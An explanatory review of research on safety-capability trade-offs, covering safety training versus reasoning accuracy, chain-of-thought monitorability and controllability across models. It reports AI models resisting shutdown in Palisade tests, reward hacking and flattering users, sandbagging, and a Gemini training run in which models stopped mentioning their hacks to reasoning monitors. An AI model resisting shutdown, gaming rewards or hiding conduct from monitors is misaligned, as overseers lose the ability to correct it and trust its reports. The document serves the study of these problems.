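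OpenAI found a trade-off when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had people rank the model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and rewarded the language model for answers that the second model scored highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Yet people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Mixing in further training on ordinary text greatly reduced the losses in test performance, and people liked the answers just as much. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) later reported that such losses grew as this kind of training pushed the reward higher.

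Anthropic's next experiment gave the opposite result for large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) rewarded models both for helping users and for avoiding harm. Small models then did worse on standard tests, a decline the researchers call a severe "alignment tax". Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on standard tests without worked examples, and about the same on tests with them. The training also improved the programming of models already specialised in code. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warn that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

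### Safety training for reasoning models

Large losses of capability from safety training reappeared once researchers began to study reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models, each with 32 billion parameters and built from the same Qwen model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The responses in one dataset consisted of a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, contained long written reasoning. The table gives each model's accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test that requires PhD-level knowledge, followed by the share of 1,000 new harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer (both in per cent).

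| Stage | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek32B | LIMO32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 58.6 / 60.4 | 55.6 / 50.7 | 49.5 / 29.5 |
| After short refusals | 35.4 / 0.8 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 34.9 / 1.2 |
| After SafeChain | 51.5 / 30.8 | 54.6 / 42.1 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 points. Averaged over GPQA and two mathematics tests, s1.1-32B fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The original Qwen model scored 40.8% before it was trained to reason at length, so the safety training more than reversed the gain from reasoning training. A likely reason is that 1,000 examples of very brief thinking taught the model to think briefly about everything.

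SafeChain lowered accuracy less, but it also reduced harmful answers less. LIMO32B got worse on both measures, with accuracy falling by 8 points and harmful answers rising by 1 point. Huang and colleagues also give an example in which s1.1-32B answers a "harmful" question that only asks for a Spanish swear word. The model found the word before safety training, but after SafeChain it still tried to answer and got it wrong.

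Huang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their safety data contained only harmful questions, so nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for continuing to reason well. They also ran no control in which the same model trained on 1,000 short answers to harmless questions. If accuracy fell just as far in that control, the cause would be the short answers rather than the safety training. SafeChain had reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

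### When two sets of training data conflict

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new skill and hope that its earlier safety training survives. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse two precautions. One is to keep some safety examples in the training and give them a weight λ. Chen and colleagues prove that the capability lost, measured as extra error in predicting the right answers, is then at most

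λ × Σ D(x) × KL(x),

where the sum covers only prompts x that occur in both the safety data and the task data. D(x) is the share of the safety data that prompt x makes up, and KL(x) is a measure of how much the two datasets' answers to it differ. For example, suppose λ is 0.5, a tenth of the safety data overlaps with the task data, and the answers to those prompts differ by 2. The loss can't exceed 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. If no prompts overlap, or if the answers agree, the limit is zero.

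A larger λ tightens the corresponding limit on lost safety and loosens this one. How much safety is lost also depends on how closely the developer's safety examples resemble the original ones, which the model's maker may not have released.

These theorems give an upper limit on what a developer could lose, but they don't prove that any loss will occur, so the word "fundamental" overstates what they show. They also assume a model flexible enough to learn both sets of answers, which may be why alignment taxes appear in small models but not in larger ones.

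In tests on Llama-2-7B, capability loss was smallest after fine-tuning on code, whose prompts had little in common with the alignment data. Fine-tuning on general instructions, which overlapped more, caused a larger loss. These results support the claim about overlapping data. But the "safety" data was also a general collection of instructions, with answers from GPT-4, and Chen and colleagues measured prediction error, so the tests don't show how often a fine-tuned model would give harmful answers.

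The other precaution is to keep the weights close to those of the safe model. In the same tests, this preserved the earlier training well but limited learning of the new skill more than the first precaution did. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found a similar trade-off with SafeLoRA, a popular fine-tuning method designed to preserve safety. In two Llama models, SafeLoRA improved safety and lowered accuracy on all four training datasets. Qwen models showed no consistent pattern, and one trained on science questions became both less safe and less accurate.

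Training can also shift values that nobody targeted. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) steered four language models towards or away from values such as security and hedonism, and measured how strongly the models' judgements on ten groups of values moved together. Their "tax" counts any joint movement, whether welcome or not, and they did not measure capability. When they used prompts alone, nearly all the scores lay between 0.09 and 0.15, so they differed little across models and values.

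They also trained Qwen to be less power-seeking, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. About a third of the way through training, the intended shift was 0.120 and the tax was 0.126. By the end, the shift had fallen to 0.109 and the tax had risen to 0.158, so stopping earlier would have been better on both measures.

### Safety lost through reasoning

Huang and colleagues' data also shows the reverse effect, that training a model to reason can make it less safe. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test questions. The three reasoning models built from it gave harmful answers to between 29.5% and 60.4%, and the ones that gained the most accuracy became the most harmful.

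A model can become less safe even when its weights stay the same. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns written reasoning on or off, and Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared the two settings at four model sizes. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size:

| Parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
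|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the largest model was small enough that it could have been due to chance. When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful help in the written reasoning, the increase was clear at all four model sizes, between 5 and 13 points. A model may therefore work out harmful details in reasoning the user can see, then refuse in its answer.

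Reasoning makes a larger difference when prompts are adversarial. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that models refused more than 99% of plainly worded harmful requests with or without reasoning. When the researchers disguised the requests, reasoning often made refusals less reliable. It lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 92% to 57% with one kind of disguise and from 46% to 40% with another. Wu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought draws the model's attention away from the original request.

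A second, weaker kind of evidence is the "alignment loss rate", the share of a model's accuracy on ordinary mathematics and logic problems that it loses when the question contains distracting text. For Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics, the rate rose from 9% without reasoning to 33% with the longest reasoning. But its accuracy on the distracting questions also rose, from 28.8% to 32.9%. The loss rate increased because accuracy without the distracting text rose even more. Mathematics scores are also weak evidence about alignment.

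Models that reason more aren't necessarily less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models. Safety seems to depend on what a model has learned to reason about. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that two Phi-4 models with strong general reasoning did worse on safety tasks than the paper's own models, which were trained specifically to reason about safety.

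### Rewards that a model can cheat

Besides weakening refusals, capability training can cause broader misalignment if it leads to reward hacking, such as a coding model passing its tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in November 2025. According to the summary in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), models that learned to cheat in the company's real training tasks became misaligned more generally, both on safety tests and in realistic work as agents. Several remedies helped, including more varied safety training. Eshuijs and colleagues complain that such studies of private models disclose too little about the training for outsiders to repeat them.

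Their own experiment trained 11 open models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to advise simulated users and rewarded them for pleasing those users. Half of the users mainly wanted approval. In one conversation, an aspiring fashion model asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the AI model eventually learned to reply "Go for it!" A tactful, safe answer could have earned just as high a reward.

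Larger models exploited such users less when acting as a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). As a life coach, the model received an explicit description of the user as insecure and easily persuaded. In the other two settings, it had to infer from the user's writing what they wanted to hear, which larger models are presumably better at. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would turn harmful.

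These experiments fit the theory of proxies better than the theory of a limited budget. The models became less safe because the reward reinforced behavior its designers did not want, so fixing the reward might preserve the capability gain without the harm.

### Training that kept both

Capability training may preserve safety if its reward is hard to cheat. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded only answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

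In their analysis, a model has several approaches to each question, and training multiplies the probability of each approach by e^(g/β) before rescaling the total to 1. Here g is the approach's success rate, and β sets how firmly the training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose β is 1 and a model uses two approaches equally often, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. Training raises the share of the successful approach from 50% to 73%. If the model was 90% safe to begin with, the effect on safety depends on which approach is safer:

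| Safety of successful approach | Safety of failing approach | Overall safety after training |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 100% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 95% |

So the same training can reduce safety, leave it unchanged or improve it. Cho and colleagues prove that safety stays constant if success and safety are statistically independent, but whether they are independent is most of what is in dispute. Their analysis also treats each question separately, so in theory the model's response to a harmful request doesn't change, because that request earns no mathematics reward. In a real model, the same weights handle mathematics and harmful requests, and training on one can change how the model responds to the other.

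The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 1,418 unsafe instructions, and found that reinforcement learning on mathematics or code improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety. They compared these models with others that had learned by imitating worked solutions, including s1.1-32B, which gave harmful answers 60.4% of the time in tests by Huang and colleagues. Both kinds started from the same Qwen model, so the training method probably explains much of the difference in safety. But some of the training used school-level arithmetic problems, which would have changed a 32-billion-parameter model only slightly.

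Tests of OLMo 3, a family of open models, partly support this. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model with different rewards, and Latif and colleagues tested the resulting versions for safety. Mathematics training lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 39.0% to 35.1% on one test but raised it from 35.4% to 39.2% on another, so it had no clear effect. On the first test, training to follow instructions lowered the rate to 10.3% and training on a mix of tasks lowered it to 20.2%, but a version labelled "General" had a rate of 55.7%. The choice of reward evidently affects safety more than the use of reinforcement learning does.

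Safety training can also have little effect on capability. Latif and colleagues repaired a small reasoning model with 30 training prompts. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. A more common method, which used 1,000 prompts, left unsafe responses at 15.2%, and the model solved ten fewer problems. Each method was run only once, and the same AI judge scored both the training and the test. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding alignment data at the start of training, when a model first learns from large amounts of text, had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

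### Why the results disagree

Model size explains some of the pattern, since Bai and colleagues found taxes in small models and gains in large ones. It can't explain all of it, because Huang and colleagues found a tax in models with 32 billion parameters, which is between the two sizes that gained from Bai and colleagues' training.

The source of the training data looks more important. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point of accuracy when trained on SafeChain, whose examples came from a closely related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar data does less damage. But SafeChain also reduced harmful answers by less than 9 points, so it may simply have changed the model less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *ThinkSafe* (2026) both try to lower the safety tax by using safety data closer to what the model would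 write itself. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own answers. Eshuijs and colleagues found that this preserves some protection, because a model that hardly ever produces a harmful answer gives the training little harmful behavior to reinforce. Training on text from other sources removes that protection.

The order of training also matters. If a model trains first on reasoning and then only on refusals, nothing in the second stage trains it to retain the reasoning. Ouyang and colleagues avoided much of this loss by mixing in ordinary text. DeepSeek says the last stage of R1's training aimed to improve harmlessness and reasoning at the same time, so the strictly separate stages in *Safety Tax* simplify how R1's developers worked.

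Finally, researchers measure different things. A study that used only plain harmful requests would have missed nearly all of the loss that Wu and colleagues found with disguised ones. A model that answers a harmful question with gibberish may also look safe, so *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* marks models whose answers have become incoherent. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety but did not calculate an average effect because the tests and conditions differed too much, and an average safety tax would have the same problem.

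### What carries over to frontier models

The recent training experiments with published details mostly used open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and often only about a thousand examples. Frontier developers have far larger models and can train them on much more varied data, so the loss of 7 or 31 points in s1.1-32B can't be used to estimate the loss in frontier models. The gains in Bai and colleagues' models don't show what happens in frontier models either, because those models date from 2022 and had not learned to reason at length.

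The mechanisms are more likely than the numbers to carry over to stronger models. Later training can undo earlier training in models of any size, and Anthropic observed cheating spread in its own training tasks. The favourable results refute the claim that every gain in reasoning must reduce safety, but only for models far weaker than today's best.

Most of these studies also measure safety by refusals, which would miss the damage an agent can do while carrying out a harmless request. To measure the tax in frontier models, a company would have to publish scores for the same model before and after safety training. Those scores would have to cover the model's refusals, its behavior as an agent, and its willingness to help with harmless requests.

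## Experiments on whether more capable models are harder to instruct and monitor

Researchers have separately tested whether people can instruct, monitor and stop a model, and the results are mixed. This is partly because developers can make a model more capable by making it larger or by letting it reason for longer, and these methods affect control differently.

### Following instructions while solving problems

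*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, which tests whether reasoning models follow users' instructions while solving mathematics problems. Each of its 420 problems, which range from primary-school sums to olympiad questions, comes with one, two or three instructions, such as to answer in Chinese, use no commas or finish with an exact phrase. A short program can check whether the model followed them.

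All 23 models did badly. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction in 50.71% of its answers, and the worst did so in 7.62%. Size was a poor predictor of a model's score, since Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 44% and a model with 70 billion scored 41%.

Across the 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested, those that solved more problems without added instructions also tended to follow every instruction in a larger share of their answers, with a correlation of about +0.77. This suggests the opposite of the paper's conclusion that models which reason better are often worse at following instructions. The correlation doesn't prove that better reasoning improves instruction-following, because general training quality may affect both. The Qwen3 models, for example, did well on both measures, perhaps because their developers trained them better in general.

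Adding the instructions lowered accuracy in 21 of the 23 models. Qwen3-14B fell from 71% to 64%, and a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 53% to 32%. Fu and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between obedience and reasoning, but the instructions may simply have made the task harder, just as a person would probably make more mistakes in a proof if they had to write it without commas. The drop in accuracy would then not show that better reasoning makes a model less obedient.

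The loss of accuracy does not seem to come from following the instructions, since a model that followed them more often could lose much less. The small DeepSeek model followed all its instructions only 17% of the time and lost 40% of its correct answers, while Qwen3-32B followed all of its instructions 44% of the time and lost less than 4%.

Fu and colleagues also report that few answers were both correct and fully compliant. This would be expected even if correctness and compliance were unrelated, so it does not by itself support their inference that models sacrifice one goal for the other. The small DeepSeek model solved 32% of the problems and complied on 17%. If the two were unrelated, it would do both on only about 5% of problems, solve without complying on about 26%, and comply without solving on about 12%.

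### What reasoning training does to obedience

Better evidence comes from experiments in which Fu and colleagues trained four small Qwen models on mathematics and tested them before and after. The largest effect was in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Followed every instruction | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
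| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The first three kinds of training made this model much better at mathematics and clearly worse at following instructions. In the other three models, compliance never fell by more than about 2 percentage points (nine of the 420 problems). A drop that small in any one model could be chance, though nearly all the changes were downwards.

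The last row of the table shows the results of adding a small bonus for separating the reasoning from the answer with special markers. With that bonus, Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its ability to follow instructions and still gained 11 points in mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved on both measures, from 10.0% to 11.0% on instructions and from 1.2% to 11.2% in mathematics. The bonus made no clear difference to the two models already specialised in mathematics. None of these rewards depended on whether the model did what the user asked, so the losses in instruction-following look like those expected from formal models when a proxy leaves out part of the goal.

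Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning is part of the cause, because it puts more text between the instruction and the answer. Answers that followed longer reasoning did comply less often, but harder problems also produce longer reasoning. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, they gave the small DeepSeek model the same set of easy problems and made it continue each time it was about to stop reasoning. Compliance fell steadily as they made it continue more often.

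They also trained that model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), accuracy rose from 36.1% to 40.0%, and the model fully complied on just one problem fewer than before. With a limit of 8,000, it fully complied on 11 fewer problems than with the shorter limit, and accuracy rose no further. Most of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and compliance therefore came from raising the limit past the point where extra length was useful.

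Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised full compliance in Qwen3-32B from 44% to 59%, while accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. In another model, compliance barely rose and accuracy fell from 52% to 30%. This supports the idea that distance from the instruction affects compliance, but repeating the instruction interrupts the model's reasoning, which may itself cause mistakes.

All the models in MathIF date from May 2025 or earlier, so the best score of 50.71% does not show how well the frontier models of late 2026 would do. Newer models still have trouble with some restrictions, as GPT-5.2 did in the adversarial test by Li and colleagues.

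### How researchers measure monitorability

People can't read everything an agent writes, so developers often use a second model as a monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments, of how much such a monitor can learn. They fall into three groups:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint that points to a particular answer. The monitor has to work out from the written reasoning whether the hint affected the answer.
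- Process tests use problems that have only a few possible solutions. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests look for something researchers can check in the result, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

The usual score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

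OpenAI found that reading a model's chain of thought was much more effective than looking only at its actions and answers in almost every setting. Most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and the same model became easier to monitor when it thought for longer. One exception was a test of whether models give answers merely to please the user, where monitorability was very low. Only the outcome-property tests directly measure whether bad conduct is detected, since a model could mention every hint it used and still leave cheating out of its reasoning.

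Monitors also did better when researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything sketchy. The improvement was smaller when the monitor was given the model's reply but not the reasoning behind it.

### The monitorability tax

Larger models can do more computation for each word they write, so more of their reasoning could happen without appearing in the text. To test whether this makes them harder to monitor, OpenAI varied the computing power used for initial training by a factor of about 100 across a family of models. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.

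To separate the effect of size from that of capability, OpenAI ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models at settings where their average scores on three capability tests were equal. A small model at high reasoning effort can match a large model at low effort, and when they matched, the small model was generally easier to monitor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model scores 70% with little reasoning and a small model needs eight times as much text to reach the same score. The developer could use the extra computing power to run the small model and get reasoning that is easier to monitor, or let the large model think for longer and reach 73%. OpenAI calls the disadvantage of choosing the small model the monitorability tax, by analogy with the alignment tax. Here the tax is 3 points of capability. Users might also have to wait longer, which OpenAI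 did not count.

OpenAI trained each model in this family only once, so differences between them could partly be due to chance. The medium-sized model's results noticeably did not fit the pattern of the others. The capability tests covered the same kinds of task as the training, and the tax could be larger on unfamiliar tasks.

The comparison shows that more capable models can be easier or harder to monitor, depending on how developers improve them. Getting a higher score through longer written reasoning makes a model easier to monitor, while getting the same score through a larger model that reasons less makes it harder.

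A technique that does more reasoning outside the text could remove the benefit of longer thinking. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use such a technique, called recurrent depth. This generally means passing information through the same layers of a model several times before it writes the next word. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, according to safety researchers, Astra reasoned less in visible text. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors had asked developers to report such changes.

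### How monitorability changes during training

Reinforcement learning could also make reasoning less informative, even if nobody rewards or penalises the reasoning itself. For example, a limit on length encourages a model to write down less of its reasoning. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its frontier training runs and found that it rose in the early steps and did not materially decline afterwards. Two runs can't rule out a decline in other runs or at a much larger scale.

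In the original study, the test for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, did seem to show a decline late in training. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) traced the drop to a statistical error. The test runs a model on each question 30 times with an intervention and 30 times without it. If the unwanted answer is more common with the intervention, the original method treats the difference as a real effect and tests whether the monitor can explain it. But when the intervention has no effect, chance alone produces a positive difference on nearly half the questions, and the monitor loses points for failing to detect sandbagging that didn't happen.

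Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 60% of the runs to decide whether a question showed a large enough effect and calculating the score from the other 40%, so a lucky result in the first group didn't inflate the score. After about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions passed, too few to report a score. The correction removes the evidence that monitorability declined on this test, but it doesn't show that monitorability did not decline, because there was hardly any sandbagging to monitor after that point.

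In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two smaller models, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, on different kinds of data. They rewarded only correct answers and proper format. In the first 300 steps, monitorability rose by between 0.06 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09. The early figures use the best result within the first 300 steps, so they somewhat exaggerate the gain if the scores are noisy.

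Higher capability did not reliably bring higher monitorability. On mathematics, the two rose together in the DeepSeek model but moved in opposite directions in the Qwen model. Training only on instruction following made the DeepSeek model easier to monitor but substantially worse at its tasks. Mixing that data with mathematics, code and science generally improved both capability and monitorability, so the loss of capability came from the narrow training rather than from monitorability itself.

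Training for 600 steps on the other subjects and then 600 on instruction following gave the best results. The DeepSeek model reached a peak score of 0.57, compared with 0.42 for a model that never trained on instructions. Part of that advantage may come from the extra training, since the comparison model trained for only 800 steps.

Xiong and colleagues also varied how much the DeepSeek model could write during training. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29 but slightly improved performance. OpenAI found that longer thinking improves monitorability, but it gave a finished model more time to think, while Xiong and colleagues changed what the model learned to write. Developers might therefore do best to train a model to reason concisely and then let it reason longer on important tasks, though results from one small model trained on mathematics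 are not enough to settle this.

These scores could also be misleading. The models that became easier to monitor paid more attention to the prompt, and their answers often depended less on their written reasoning. Most of the tests put a hint in the prompt, so a model that refers to its prompt more often will mention the hint more often and get a better score. As a check, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and recorded whether the answer changed with it. The results agreed well with the main scores for the Qwen model, but less consistently for the DeepSeek model.

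### When training penalises the reasoning

None of the training described so far directly rewarded or penalised what the models wrote in their reasoning. If a monitor finds evidence of cheating there, an obvious next step is to penalise the model for it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did this by accident, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning.

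Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, states that the frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61% during training, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

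If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. On that reading, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. This is an especially awkward case of Goodhart's law because the measure that stopped working was the one people would have used to notice the problem.

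In a similar Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the silence about hacks in the affected run. However, the affected run was small and did not produce any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply to other training.

Reasoning that mentioned a hack received a lower score, so training made such reasoning less common, whether or not the hack itself disappeared. This could happen without the model intending to hide anything. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI says it also avoids strong direct pressure on the chain of thought. This policy leaves some unpleasant reasoning in place so that monitors can still find it.

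### Whether models allow people to stop them

Monitoring helps only if people can act on what they find. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow it. Without that instruction it interfered in 79 of 100, compared with 9 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such large differences between capable models suggest that the developer's training affects this behaviour more than capability alone does.

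Palisade suggested that the models resisted shutdown because training may reward them more for getting past obstacles than for following instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued instead that the models faced conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

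That is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, because clearer wording should not remove such a drive. But confusion may not explain everything. In later tests, which included newer models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, Palisade found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules. And even if ambiguity is the whole explanation, an operator in an emergency may not have time to word an instruction perfectly.

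### When parts of controllability conflict

Obedience and monitorability are both parts of controllability, but increasing one can reduce the other. If a model could follow any instruction about how to write its chain of thought, a user could tell it to leave out every mention of a forbidden plan, or the model might do so on its own after learning that someone was monitoring it.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it in lowercase or avoid certain words. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised their scores only slightly.

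OpenAI considers this failure good news, because a model that can't control simple features of its reasoning probably can't disguise it well either. The finding may not hold for every developer's models. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the test existed, controlled its reasoning much better than any current model, and that Gemini models in general controlled theirs better than OpenAI's.

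The results on control of reasoning also differ from those on obedience and monitorability:

| Change | Following instructions about the answer | Ease of monitoring | Control over its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | No consistent effect | Lower at equal capability | Somewhat higher |
| Longer reasoning | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| More reinforcement learning | Often lower, depending on the reward | Little change, or an early gain | Lower |

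Longer reasoning therefore makes a model easier to monitor but, at least in the small models Fu and colleagues tested, less likely to follow detailed instructions. A developer that combines monitorability and instruction-following into a single controllability score could miss both effects.

OpenAI's argument is weakest where it treats a model's ability to follow odd instructions as evidence of its ability to hide misconduct. Writing every word in lowercase requires constant attention, but leaving out one incriminating sentence might not. Google's accidental penalty also made a model's reasoning less revealing, although no one had asked the model to control it. OpenAI accepts that a model's poor control over its reasoning does not guarantee good monitoring, and says that direct pressure on the reasoning can make monitoring fail.

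Training models to follow instructions can make them easier to monitor, as it did in experiments by Xiong and colleagues. But those instructions concerned the task, not how the model should write its reasoning. A developer can train a model to follow users' instructions about its answers without training it to follow their instructions about its chain of thought.

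## Comparisons across many released models

Training experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, but mostly in small models. Researchers can also compare dozens of released models, including some of the most capable, to check whether those with higher capability scores are safer. The relation they find ranges from strongly positive to fairly strongly negative, depending mainly on which safety test they use and which models they include.

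### One capability score from many benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It first rescaled each benchmark so that the models' scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, a benchmark with scores between 10 and 90 would count for far more than one with scores between 70 and 80.

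They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark results that varies most across the models. A model's value on that sum is its capability score. The scores ran from −7.56 for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

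The last step was to rank the models by capability and by safety and compare the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is +1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. For example, suppose the models that come first to fifth on capability come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety. Four of them are one place off, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = +0.8.

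### Knowing what is right and doing it

Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model. Some of their results for chat models were:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | +82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | +81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
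| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability benchmark did. A developer could train a larger model, get a better ETHICS score and announce progress on safety without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The improvement may still be real, since a model that produces fewer falsehoods will mislead fewer people, but it comes with greater capability anyway.

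ETHICS tests what a model knows, while the sycophancy test and MACHIAVELLI test what it tends to do. A model can know that flattery is wrong and still flatter. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the change of sign, but they warn against relying on it without measuring each new test. For example, they used two standard formulas to measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One correlated with accuracy at 95.5% and the other at 20.1%.

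The negative results need caution too. Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between models, and their MACHIAVELLI scores varied little. The figures also cover only models from 2024 or earlier.

### A trade-off that disappeared

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Results from the first seven models seemed to show a trade-off between two kinds of safety. The models that were best at recognising harmless activity in other agents' logs tended to complete more of the harmful tasks they were given. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64 for those seven models, but +0.02 when the sample grew to 18.

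Seven models are too few for such a comparison. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would show a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, by chance about one time in seven. The correlation for 18 models is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer is left out.

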